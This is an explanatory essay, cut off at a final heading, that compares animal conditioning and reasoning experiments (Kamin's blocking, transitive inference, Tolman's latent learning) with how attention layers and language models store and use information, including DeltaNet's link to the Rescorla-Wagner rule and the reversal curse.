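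The rats pressed a bar for food. Four times a day a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin counted the presses during the signal (D) and in the three minutes before it (P):

suppression ratio = D / (D + P)

A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether. At the end, Kamin tested every group with the light alone.

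| Group | First phase | Second phase | Ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Control | None | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Reverse order | Noise and light, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |
| Noise only | Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |

The control group learned to fear the light in eight trials. The blocked group had the same eight trials but reacted to the light no more than rats for which the light had never preceded a shock. Its earlier experience with the noise had blocked learning about the light. The reverse-order group had as many shocks as the blocked group and still learned about the light, so the number of shocks can't explain the blocked group's failure. Kamin found the same pattern when he swapped the roles of noise and light.

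Rats trained to expect a shock from a noise noticed when a light was added. Of 153 such rats, 106 became less suppressed when the light first joined the noise, and only 17 became more suppressed. This contradicted Kamin's first explanation, that the rats failed to notice the light. Kamin then proposed that animals learn only when the outcome surprises them. If so, a stronger shock should restore learning. When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes as the light was added, the suppression ratio for the light fell to 0.14. It was 0.36 for rats that had received the strong shock from the start, so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength.

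A similar effect, which psychologists call overshadowing, can happen without any earlier training. When Kamin paired the light with a much fainter noise from the start, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise.

Maes and colleagues failed to find blocking in 15 experiments with rats and mice. Seraganian (2022) replies in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* that several of these experiments could hardly have detected it. In three, the control animals barely responded to the added cue, which left little response to block. In ten, the animals perceived both cues through the same sense, so they may have applied what they had learned about one to the other. However, Maes and colleagues used a stricter control group than Kamin's. Their control animals first learned about an unrelated cue, so they received the same number of shocks as the blocked animals.

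### Two learning rules

Suppose V is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, λ is the size of the outcome, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If co-occurrence is enough for learning, then every cue that is present changes by

change in V = a · λ

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a different rule:

change in V = a · (λ − sum of V for all cues present)

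The part in brackets is the prediction error. When the cues already predict the outcome, the error is zero and the animal learns nothing, as Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) explain in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*. By the end of Kamin's first phase, the noise predicted the shock, so little error remained and the rats learned little about the light. A stronger shock raises λ and creates a new error. In overshadowing, the cues share one error, and the animal learns mostly about the more noticeable cue because it has the higher learning rate.

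Engineers call this formula the delta rule. It is a special case of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. If the prediction is a plain sum and the loss is half the squared error, a small gradient descent step changes each V in proportion to the error.

Blocking fits the Rescorla-Wagner rule but does not prove it. *PALMS* (2026), a program for simulating conditioning, offers a second explanation based on Nicholas Mackintosh's theory, in which an animal's attention to a cue depends on how well the cue has predicted outcomes. Researchers can read an attention layer's rule in its code, rather than having to infer it from behaviour as they do with rats.

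### Attention as a memory of keys and values

For every word or piece of a word, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer searches with the query, finds stored items by their keys, and retrieves their values. In softmax attention, the standard kind, the layer keeps every key and value. It compares the current query with all the earlier keys and returns an average of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. Long inputs require a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.

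Linear attention saves this cost by keeping one table of fixed size, S. In its simplest form, it stores a key k with a value v like this:

S ← S + kᵀv

Here kᵀv is the table of products of each number in k with each number in v. To retrieve a value with a query q, the layer computes qS. If the keys have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, a query equal to k returns exactly v.

A variant called DeltaNet first looks up what S already returns for the key, and stores only the difference:

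S ← S + β · kᵀ(v − kS)

The delta rule changes nothing if the right value is already stored, whereas simple linear attention would add it a second time. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) therefore describes the delta rule as an improvement on the older way of storing keys and values.

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that DeltaNet's formula is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, term for term. The key is the cue, the value is the outcome, and S holds the strengths of the links between them. kS is the summed prediction of all the cues present, v − kS is the prediction error, and β is the learning rate. A query corresponds to the cue in a final test. Simple linear attention matches the co-occurrence rule in the same way, provided that the layer doesn't rescale its output.

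This follows from substituting one set of symbols for the other, so it needs no experiment. It concerns only what a layer stores while it processes a single input (in-context learning). Ordinary training sets the weights that produce keys, values and queries, and these weights stay fixed during that processing.

### What follows by algebra

Because the formulas match, we can calculate the amount of blocking in DeltaNet. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the outcome has size 1. Cue A appears with the outcome three times, and its strength rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Cue B then appears together with A. In the control condition, an unrelated cue replaces A in the first three pairings, so A and B both start from 0.

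| | Blocked | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of A before B joins it | 0.875 | 0 |
| Prediction error on the first joint trial | 0.125 | 1 |
| Strength B gains (half the error) | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| Strength of A and B together afterwards | 1 | 1 |

In both conditions the two cues now predict the outcome perfectly, so further joint trials change nothing. Qiao measures blocking by how far the response to B falls short of the control response:

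blocking index = 1 − blocked response / control response = 1 − 0.0625/0.5 = 0.875

For any learning rate a and number of earlier pairings p, this equals 1 − (1 − a)^p. Under the co-occurrence rule, B gains the same amount whatever A predicts, so the index is 0.

The number of joint trials does not appear in the formula, which agrees with Kamin's results. In a companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin reported that four earlier noise trials blocked learning partly (a ratio of 0.26) and 16 blocked it fully. Giving the rats 24 joint trials instead of eight left the ratio at 0.45. Gated DeltaNet, a popular relative of DeltaNet, behaves differently because it also fades the whole table a little at each step, so A's prediction weakens and B can catch up. With a learning rate of 0.3, eight earlier pairings and 10% fading per step, the index falls from 0.712 after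 one joint trial to 0.156 after 16.

### The same trials in reverse order

Forward blocking can't distinguish some rules from each other. A layer called MesaNet computes the table that best fits all the pairs so far at every step, while DeltaNet takes one small step towards fitting the latest pair. Both are designed to reduce the same squared error, and both show forward blocking.

Qiao separates them with backward blocking, in which A and B first appear together and A then appears alone. After the joint trials, both layers give each cue a strength of about 0.5. When A alone is followed by the full outcome, MesaNet has to satisfy two equations:

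A + B = 1 and A = 1

The only solution is B = 0, so the response to B disappears although B was absent from the later trials. DeltaNet changes only its responses to cues that are present, so its response to B stays at 0.5. In simulations of the rules alone, the response to B fell from 0.49997 to 0.00012 under MesaNet's rule and stayed at 0.500 under DeltaNet's. If the keys for A and B overlap, DeltaNet's response to B rises, because training A also strengthens the part they share. Qiao did not repeat this test on trained networks.

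Kamin's reverse-order rats had this sequence. They responded less to the light than the control group did, as backward blocking would predict, but they also waited four days longer for their test. Using further control groups, Kamin showed that the delay could account for the difference.

### What trained networks did

The calculations assume that different cues have keys that don't overlap, and that two cues shown together produce the sum of their keys. In a trained network neither needs to be true. Qiao therefore trained small networks on inputs that listed 4 to 16 random pairs of cues and outcomes, all in the form of lists of numbers. The networks had to give the outcome for a cue from the list. Qiao then froze the weights and tested the networks on conditioning sequences, which had never occurred in training. These are the main results for networks with one layer:

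| Type of attention | Blocking score | Share of old link left after re-pairing | Response lost in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.259 | 0.065 | 13.9% |
| Simple linear | 0.020 | 0.689 | 0.3% |
| Softmax | 0.006 | 0.676 | 94.2% |

Qiao's blocking score comes from presenting B together with a cue that predicted a different outcome. If B's link to its own outcome is weak, the other cue dominates the network's answer, whereas a strong link produces a mixture of the two outcomes. Testing B alone can hide blocking, because the answer can point towards the right outcome even when the link is weak.

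Only the networks with error correction showed substantial blocking. As the formula predicts, DeltaNet's score rose with the number of earlier pairings, from about 0.17 after one to 0.26 after four, while the scores of the other kinds of network hardly changed. Two-layer networks gave nearly the same scores.

The formula is much less accurate about the size of the effect. At the trained networks' learning rates, it predicts an index of about 0.96, but the index measured inside the attention layer was 0.47. Qiao replayed the layer's calculations, replacing the formula's assumptions one at a time with what the network did. Nearly all of the gap came from the keys for joint cues, which were not the sum of the separate cues' keys. This was partly because DeltaNet rescales every key to the same length.

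### Replacing an old link

The re-pairing column shows results for inputs that paired a cue five times with one outcome and then five times with another. DeltaNet almost completely replaced the old link, while the other networks kept both. This could matter when a document gives a meeting time and later corrects it, because a layer that overwrites would return the new time, while one that accumulates would return a blend of the two.

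Here too the algebra predicts the order better than the amounts. The old link should survive fully in linear attention and at half strength in softmax attention, but the two types of trained network scored almost the same. This is probably because they were trained to get the direction of the answer right, not its size. An equal mixture of two unrelated outcomes points halfway between them, so its similarity to each is 0.71.

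Softmax networks can avoid blending old and new outcomes. In another of Qiao's tasks, every cue changed its outcome partway through the input, and softmax networks scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.964 for DeltaNet and 0.854 for simple linear attention. They apparently learned to prefer the later pairing when the task required it. The 0.676 in the table comes from softmax networks that had no practice with changing outcomes, so it isn't a fixed limit of softmax attention.

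### Extinction and the return of a response

In extinction, a cue appears repeatedly without its outcome, and the animal gradually stops responding. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce this because the missing outcome creates a negative error. Under the co-occurrence rule, an outcome of zero adds nothing to the table, so the response doesn't decline. In Qiao's simulations of the bare rules, DeltaNet lost 97% of its response and linear attention lost none.

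The trained DeltaNet networks lost only 13.9%, and they lost 9.3% even when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. Some of the loss was specific to the cue, though. In a test with two cues, the response to the extinguished cue fell by 10.5% and the response to the other by 1.6%. The large figure for softmax attention depends on how the cues are encoded. In that experiment, each cue had a few input numbers of its own. When Qiao trained and tested one-layer softmax networks with cues spread across all the input numbers, the networks lost only 3.1%.

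Extinction doesn't erase what an animal has learned. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* describes the usual evidence, called ABA renewal. An animal learns a response in one place (A), undergoes extinction in another (B), and often responds again when it returns to A. The comparison group stays in the same place throughout.

Paskewitz and colleagues show that the Rescorla-Wagner rule produces some renewal if the surroundings count as a cue, even though the rule describes extinction as unlearning. During extinction, the new place acquires a negative strength and becomes a safety signal. It then accounts for part of the missing shock, so the original cue keeps some of its strength, and the fear returns when the animal leaves that place.

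Qiao looked for more renewal than the summed strengths of cue and context would produce. This extra renewal was 38.8% in one-layer softmax networks and 43.8% in two-layer ones. Softmax attention keeps the original pairs, and when the first context returns, the query resembles those pairs more closely than the ones from extinction. Of 21 networks with error correction, 18 showed no such renewal.

Qiao interprets this as a contrast between a memory that erases and one that retains. The algebra supports that reading for the bare rule, since later pairs with unrelated keys can't restore a link once DeltaNet has removed it. The trained networks are weaker evidence, because most DeltaNet networks had lost so little of their response that there was little to renew. The three exceptions were among those that had extinguished most strongly, and two of them showed more renewal than the softmax networks.

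### From small networks to language models

Qiao's networks had one or two layers and lacked the other processing stages that normally sit between attention layers. Most language models also use softmax attention, which has no error-correcting rule for storing information because it keeps everything. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) proposes a new design that adds the delta rule to softmax attention, but it does not describe existing models.

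The results apply more directly to models that combine softmax with linear layers. Qiao says that Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use linear layers that correct errors, while MiniMax-01 uses linear layers that only accumulate. If these models behave like the small networks, swapping one kind of linear layer for the other would change how readily a model replaces early information with a later correction. Nobody has yet run Qiao's tests on such models, and their softmax layers could hide the difference.

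### A network built to be conditioned

DeltaNet's designers wanted a better memory for processing text, and its match with animal learning theory is a by-product. Other researchers build networks in order to reproduce conditioning. Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, modelled a recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back to one another, on neurons in the cortex. Each artificial neuron has two compartments. One receives the outcome, and the other receives the cue and signals from the rest of the network. The learning rule is

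change in weight = η · (actual firing rate − firing rate predicted by the second compartment) · incoming signal

This also corrects errors, but each neuron does so separately, using only the information available to it. A further signal increases η when the outcome is surprising. The network learned 16 pairs of cues and outcomes in about 500 trials, roughly 32 per pair, whereas the co-occurrence rules that Vafidis and Rangel tried failed to learn such pairs in general. The network also showed blocking, overshadowing and extinction.

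Since the researchers built error correction and surprise into the network, its results show that these mechanisms can produce blocking, but not that a brain uses them. The network also learns differently from an attention layer, because its connection weights change over hundreds of trials, as the connections in a rat's brain presumably do. Qiao's networks kept their weights fixed and stored everything within an input of at most 20 items.

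The two also differ in what remains after extinction. Animals usually relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, and so does Vafidis and Rangel's network. In Qiao's simulation of the DeltaNet rule, one new pairing after extinction produced a response only 1.06 times as large as one pairing did for a cue the layer had never stored.

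## Transitive inference in animals, people and networks

A large language model learns gradually during training, as Kamin's rats did, and also from the text it is processing, as Qiao's networks did in their tests. Transitive inference, a reasoning task that psychologists first gave to children, helps tell these two kinds of learning apart because they can lead to opposite patterns of errors.

### Five items and four pairs

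If Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, then Alice must be taller than Carol. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children can't make this inference until they are about seven. According to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, the psychologists Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children could reason this way but forgot the comparisons. Children can also solve the three-item problem without making the inference. Alice is always the taller one and Carol always the shorter one, so a child who remembers that Alice was "tall" can answer without thinking about Betty.

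In 1971 Bryant and Trabasso used five coloured rods of different lengths and trained children on the four neighbouring pairs, in which A was longer than B, B than C, C than D, and D than E. Children can answer any pair containing A or E without inference, because A was always the longer rod in training and E always the shorter. B and D were each longer in one training pair and shorter in another, and B against D is the only untrained pair without an end item. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reports that children of four, five and six passed this test.

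Animals can take the same test with food rewards in place of words. For example, a pigeon sees two shapes and gets grain for pecking the right one. Pigeons, rats and monkeys pass, and so do hens, according to *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*. Allen (2006) describes a long dispute over these results, in which some researchers take them as direct evidence that animals reason and others explain them by conditioning.

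### Scores for items or answers for pairs

An animal can pass without deducing anything if it learns one score for each item and picks the item with the higher score. To get all four training pairs right, it needs

s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(D) > s(E)

and this already makes s(B) greater than s(D). Counting rewards would not be enough, because B and D each earn food in one of their two pairs. Correcting errors is enough. Suppose the learner raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount until the difference in every training pair is 1. If all the scores start at zero, they end at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which puts B ahead of D by 2.

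A learner could instead memorise the right answer to each training pair. It would make no mistakes in training, but it would have to guess between B and D because they were not one of the four training pairs.

Memorising, however, also works for pairs that no ranking fits. Suppose the researcher adds a pair in which E beats A, so that the items form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The five differences s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and so on, up to s(E) − s(A), always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and a learner with only one score per item can't get all five pairs right. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, note that people, animals and networks can all learn such circles. All three must therefore be able to do more than compare scores.

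Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, analysed how learning systems come to make these inferences. In the version that Cheng and Lippl use, a network's output for items j and k is

f(j, k) = s(j) − s(k) + m(j, k)

where a positive output means "j wins". The last term is a memorised answer for that particular pair, and it is zero for pairs that did not occur in training. The balance between scores and memorised answers depends on how similar the network's internal activity is for different pairs:

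α = 1 − 2 · (K₁ − K₀) / (K₂ − K₀)

Here K₂ is the similarity of a pair to itself, K₁ its similarity to a pair that shares one item in the same position, and K₀ its similarity to a pair that shares none. If α is 0, the network represents the two items separately and learns only scores. If α is 1, sharing an item makes two pairs no more alike, so the network treats every pair as unrelated to the others and can only memorise. For a common design with one hidden layer, α is about 0.15. With five items, the theory gives these outputs:

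| Pair | Scores only (α = 0) | Common network (α = 0.15) | Memorised pairs only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C (trained) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B over D (untrained) | 2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| A over E (untrained) | 4 | 2.16 | 0 |

In the middle column, 0.46 of the output for B over C comes from the scores and 0.54 from memory. The theory assumes that the network finds the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training pairs. This solution relies partly on scores because the score for B helps with two training pairs, whereas a memorised answer helps with only one. Any α below 1 therefore puts B ahead of D, even though the network has no built-in rule about transitivity.

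This calculation applies to networks in which only the last layer learns and the earlier weights stay random. The outcome is harder to predict when all layers learn. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes trained networks that solved the task in different ways. One of the more intuitive solutions did not match the behavior of people who had to hold the items in memory.

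Pigeons may differ from one another too in how they choose. Drake University's *relational learning* describes an experiment in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, impaired only the pigeons that weren't relying on the items' reward values. A pigeon's correct choice of B over D therefore doesn't show how the pigeon made it.

### Two strategies with opposite errors

The symbolic distance between two items is the number of steps between them in the order, so it is 1 for neighbours and 2 for B and D. In the table above, the network's output for untrained pairs grows with this distance. If random noise affects each decision, a larger output is less likely to have the wrong sign, so the learner should make fewer mistakes on items that are farther apart. Pigeons, monkeys and people all show this symbolic distance effect.

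Someone who reads a list of unfamiliar comparisons and works through them should make more errors on pairs that are further apart in the order. It takes one step of reasoning to infer from "Ravi is taller than Tom" and "Tom is taller than Ines" that Ravi is taller than Ines. More distant pairs take more steps, and any step can go wrong.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, connect these two strategies to two kinds of learning. In-weight learning stores knowledge in a network's parameters during training, while in-context learning takes it from the current input without changing the parameters. A learner that has seen the same order many times can store a score for each item and compare the scores in one step, which Russin and colleagues call the geometric strategy. When an order appears only in the current input, chaining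 the statements together, which they call the algebraic strategy, takes less computation than working out a score for every item.

They also calculated how accuracy should change with distance d. When noise of size σ affects the comparison of scores,

chance of a correct answer = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their value of σ = 3, accuracy rises from 63% at distance one to 98% at distance six. For chaining, they assume a learner that starts at one of the two items, follows the statements in a random direction and guesses if it runs out of steps. If the limit varies between one and five steps and the list has nine items, accuracy falls from 100% for neighbours to 75% at distance six. (At that distance the learner heads for the other item half the time, which takes six steps and always ends in a guess. Otherwise it reaches the end of the list in one step, which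 also settles the question.) The percentages depend on the assumed noise and step limits, but the opposite directions don't.

### Testing networks and people on the same problems

Russin and colleagues first trained ten small transformers to solve many transitive problems by writing out intermediate steps, then trained each one further on neighbouring pairs from a single order of seven items. In one test, the models compared these familiar items with no useful information in the input, so they had to rely on their weights. In the other, they compared new items, and the input listed the neighbouring comparisons. As predicted, accuracy rose with the distance between items on the first test and fell on the second.

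The second result is less surprising than the first, because the networks had been taught to reason in steps. It also depends on which steps they learned to write. Distant pairs needed more steps in three of the four procedures that Russin and colleagues tried, but slightly fewer in the fourth. In that procedure, the networks wrote down each conclusion as they reached it ("A over C", then "A over D") instead of copying statements from the input.

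Forty people took a similar pair of tests. They learned which of seven objects some aliens preferred, in 100 trials with feedback on neighbouring pairs. With the familiar objects, accuracy rose with distance, and response times stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds for all pairs. With new objects and a display of clues, accuracy fell with distance, and response times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 for the most distant pair. Both effects on accuracy were significant for the group (p < .001), but only 22 of the 40 people showed both individually. Response times were more consistent, rising with distance on the new objects for 39 of the 40.

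The team also tested 22 language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For familiar orders, they asked about real facts, such as which of two countries has more people. For new orders, they gave the models a shuffled list of ten height comparisons between people with common names. Four models did no better than chance on the facts, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. In 15 of the other 18, accuracy without written reasoning rose with distance for the facts but fell with distance for the new orders.

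The test on new comparisons is the better controlled of the two. Nobody knows which comparisons were in the models' training data, and a text may have stated directly that India has more people than Japan. A correct answer about two distant countries could therefore be memorised rather than inferred.

Russin and colleagues also let the models reason in writing, but cut them off after different numbers of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each distance, they recorded the lowest token limit at which a model reached 90% of its best accuracy. In 18 of 19 models this limit was higher for new comparisons than for facts, and it grew with distance. It measures how much reasoning a model needed, which may be less than the model would have written without a limit.

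### Why an earlier study found the reverse

A year earlier, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used transitive inference to show how methods from animal psychology could improve tests of language models. They gave GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, six comparisons that put seven items in order, and asked about every possible pair. The items were animals in order of size, animals in the reverse of their true order, or random strings of characters. GPT-4o did best on the pairs stated in the prompt. On the other pairs, it did better the further apart the items were in the order, in all three conditions and with two wordings of the comparison. All the information about the random strings was in the prompt, so this is the opposite of what Russin and colleagues found for new comparisons.

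The end items probably account for much of the difference. Suppose a model learns which item always wins and which always loses, gets every pair containing either one right, and guesses on the rest. With seven items, an end item appears in two of the five pairs at distance two, two of the four at distance three, two of the three at distance four, and every pair at distances five and six. Its expected accuracy would be 70% at distance two, 75% at three, 83% at four and 100% at five and six. The model would show a clear symbolic distance effect without having learned the order of the five middle items.

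Russin and colleagues found that some language models did better on pairs near an end of the order, so they used lists of 11 items and asked only about the inner seven. They also scrambled the comparisons, whereas Rane and colleagues seem to have listed them in order. In an ordered list, a model could compare where the two items appear, which is easier when they are far apart. The two studies also tested different models, so these explanations remain unproven. Repeating Rane and colleagues' experiment with a scrambled list and scoring only the inner pairs would test both explanations.

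A second experiment in *Position* followed the procedure for animals more closely. In each of 60 trials, GPT-4o chose between two words that were neighbours in a hidden order of seven unrelated words, and the researchers replied "correct" or "incorrect". The model learned each pair within three to five trials. On new pairs, such as the second word against the sixth, it was right 40% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance, as we would expect from a learner that memorises pairs.

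Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences, but their result supports a narrower conclusion, about pairs the model has to learn in context. GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed during the 60 trials, whereas training changes a pigeon's brain, so the same procedure tests in-context learning in the model and something closer to in-weight learning in the bird.

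### When the statements contradict what is known

In Rane and colleagues' first experiment, some prompts also contradicted the real sizes of animals. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time when the prompt listed animals in their true order of size, 92% for random strings and 78% when the animals were in reverse order. What it had learned about real animals evidently interfered with its use of the statements in the prompt.

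Russin and colleagues studied this interference directly by setting two sources of information against each other, as in the pictures of cats with elephant skin. They trained new transformers on data in which one order was especially common, then gave them statements that agreed with that order, reversed it or shuffled it. When the statements reversed it and the networks had to answer at once, they did worse than chance on all but neighbouring pairs, because they followed the learned order. When the networks could write out intermediate steps, they increasingly followed the statements, and distant pairs needed more steps.

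People were affected too. In a second experiment, each question listed eight statements about the weights of nine animals and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. For 49 people the statements were true, and for another 50 they followed a shuffled order. Accuracy rose with distance in the first group and fell in the second. The typical person took 1.9 seconds to answer in the first group and 10.3 in the second. The shuffled group's answers show the interference most clearly:

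| Shuffled statements | Neighbouring animals | Distance two to six |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer agrees with real weights | 95% | 83–87% |
| Right answer conflicts with real weights | 76% | 56–61% |

The researchers excluded 17 people from the shuffled group and one from the other group for answering at chance. This could have biased the comparison, but the differences between the groups remained when the researchers included these people.

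Language models showed the same interference even though they were prompted to ignore outside knowledge. The researchers tested 22 models on five kinds of fact, for a total of 110 combinations. Without written reasoning, models were more accurate on true statements than on reversed ones in 81 combinations. Allowing 1,024 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on reversed statements by at least ten percentage points in 89 combinations.

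Reasoning in writing didn't always stop models from using real-world knowledge. In one problem that reversed the populations of US states, Qwen2.5-32B correctly built two chains of statements and then joined them with "Texas > Kansas", which is true of the real states but wasn't among the statements given. This led the model to the wrong answer.

### Disabling one strategy at a time

The conflict experiments show that both stored knowledge and the current input can influence an answer, but a single mechanism that weighs all the available information together could also produce this result. To test whether a network has a separate mechanism for each source, Russin and colleagues used two causal interventions, one aimed at each strategy.

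The first intervention removed the scores. If a network stores an item's rank in its internal activity, a weighted sum of that activity, like the one a linear probe computes, should be high for items at one end of the order and low for items at the other. Russin and colleagues call the direction defined by these weights the rank direction. They set the sum to the same value for every item, in every layer, and left the rest of the activity unchanged. The second intervention targeted attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each look up information separately. They picked the heads that attended most to the relevant statements while the network reasoned, and replaced each head's output with its average. They did this to two of the 32 heads in each small transformer, and to 32 of the 4,096 heads in the language model Qwen3-32B.

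| Intervention | Familiar order, no useful statements | New order, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rank direction | Accuracy falls | Not the target |
| Disable the heads that read statements | Little or no change | Accuracy falls |

Problems with familiar items and reversed statements tested whether chaining survives without the rank direction. Removing the direction left accuracy after reasoning largely intact in both the small transformers and Qwen3-32B, while disabling the heads lowered it. Together, the results form a double dissociation, because each intervention damaged one strategy and mostly spared the other. Removing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect in Qwen3-32B, so general damage can't explain the pattern.

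As the end items show, accuracy can rise with distance in a network that has never worked out the whole order, so distance effects alone can't show that a network uses a stored order. Removing the rank direction tests whether it does. In the small transformers, the researchers also reversed the direction. This pushed accuracy on familiar items below chance and reversed the distance effect, so these networks were evidently using the stored ranks.

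The evidence from Qwen3-32B is weaker. Reversing its rank direction didn't push accuracy below chance, and writing a new order into the direction shifted its answers only slightly. The model evidently needs the direction to answer well about familiar items, but it may also store rank in other places or forms. The division between heads is also less clear than the main result suggests. In the transformers from the first distance experiment, disabling two random heads during further training and testing harmed reasoning about new orders about as much as disabling the two chosen heads, so that reasoning must have been spread over many heads.

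### Which training leads to which strategy

The two strategies may compete while a learner is still training. In a 2006 study by Frank and colleagues, people who learned an order after taking midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, did better on untrained pairs. The study had only 11 people per drug, and the effect was modest (p = .03). One explanation is that people who can't reason from remembered pairs rely more on gradual learning, which gives each item a score.

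Russin and colleagues imitated the drug by disabling the heads that read statements while their transformers learned an order. The networks then did better on untrained pairs from that order and worse on new orders. However, disabling random heads also somewhat improved results on the inner pairs, and the researchers had chosen the training settings after looking at three of the ten networks. Disabling the statement-reading heads helped in six of the other seven.

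The training data had a clearer effect. The researchers trained transformers on 100 different orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared. When a few orders dominated, the networks learned those orders but were poor at reasoning about new ones. They became good at new orders when all 100 were equally common, but were then poor at remembering the orders they had trained on. Between these extremes, the same network could both remember the training orders and reason about new ones.

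Russin and colleagues took networks that could already reason in context and trained them further on between one and ten orders. As the number of orders grew, accuracy on the first order fell faster when the others rearranged the same items than when they used different items. A network can't use one score per item for two conflicting orders unless it also learns which order applies.

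## Facts learned in one form and tested in another

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which rats learned a maze but did not show it until they found food there. The rats were hungry, and each ran the maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and made fewer errors from day to day. A second group never found food and kept making many errors. A third group found food only from day 11 on. On day 12, after a single rewarded run, these rats did as well as those that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

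The rats can't have learned the route from one reward, because the rats with food from the start had needed many more rewarded runs to reach the same level. Extra days in the maze can't explain the sudden improvement either, since the group without food had just as many and showed none. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the first ten days but didn't use it until food gave them a reason to. Tolman called this latent learning.

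A researcher who accurately counted errors on day 10 would have wrongly concluded that the third group had learned very little. The rats kept making errors because a hungry rat has no reason to hurry to an empty box. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* credits the experiment with separating what an animal has learned from what it does. A language model can also pass one test of a fact and fail another, depending on how the question is asked.

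### The reversal curse

Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether the language models of the time could do the same. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on sentences about fictitious celebrities. Thirty facts had the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and thirty others had the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. Other facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. They then asked the model questions that were not in the training data.

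| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict marking, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

The model could have learned something and still scored zero, just as the rats had learned despite their errors, so the researchers also compared the probabilities it gave to different names. If it had learned even a weak link from the film to its director, then after the description it should have given "Daphne Barrington" a higher probability than a random name from the same data. They found no detectable difference.

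The way language models learn suggests an explanation. For a text made of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

so each word is predicted only from the words before it. A sentence with the name first trains P(description | name), but the reverse question requires P(name | description). Probability theory connects the two:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) · P(name) / P(description)

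A learner that kept all its probabilities consistent would learn the reverse direction of a fact without being trained on it. The loss does not enforce this consistency, because it corrects only the predictions that occur in the training sentences.

If this explanation is right, a different way of training should reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. The two models differ in other ways, but a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. The failure therefore isn't a fixed limit on what a language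 model's weights can store.

### Why the facts have to be invented

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it named the child 33% of the time, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right.

This apparent example of the same failure is much weaker evidence. As with the questions about countries' populations, outsiders can't tell whether the training text stated a correct answer directly. GPT-4 might have answered wrongly because the parent's name is rare, or because later training taught it not to reveal information about private people. Llama-1 models without such later training showed the same imbalance, which makes the last explanation less likely but leaves the others open.

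Invented facts remove most of this uncertainty. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, but the researchers controlled their order in the training sentences, so they know that no sentence about Daphne Barrington had the description first. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that they also paired names and descriptions at random, to avoid conflict with anything the model had read before. The white plastic box gave similar control over what Wood's chicks had seen. Invented facts also allow a check, because a model without the fine-tuning should do no better than chance.

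### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

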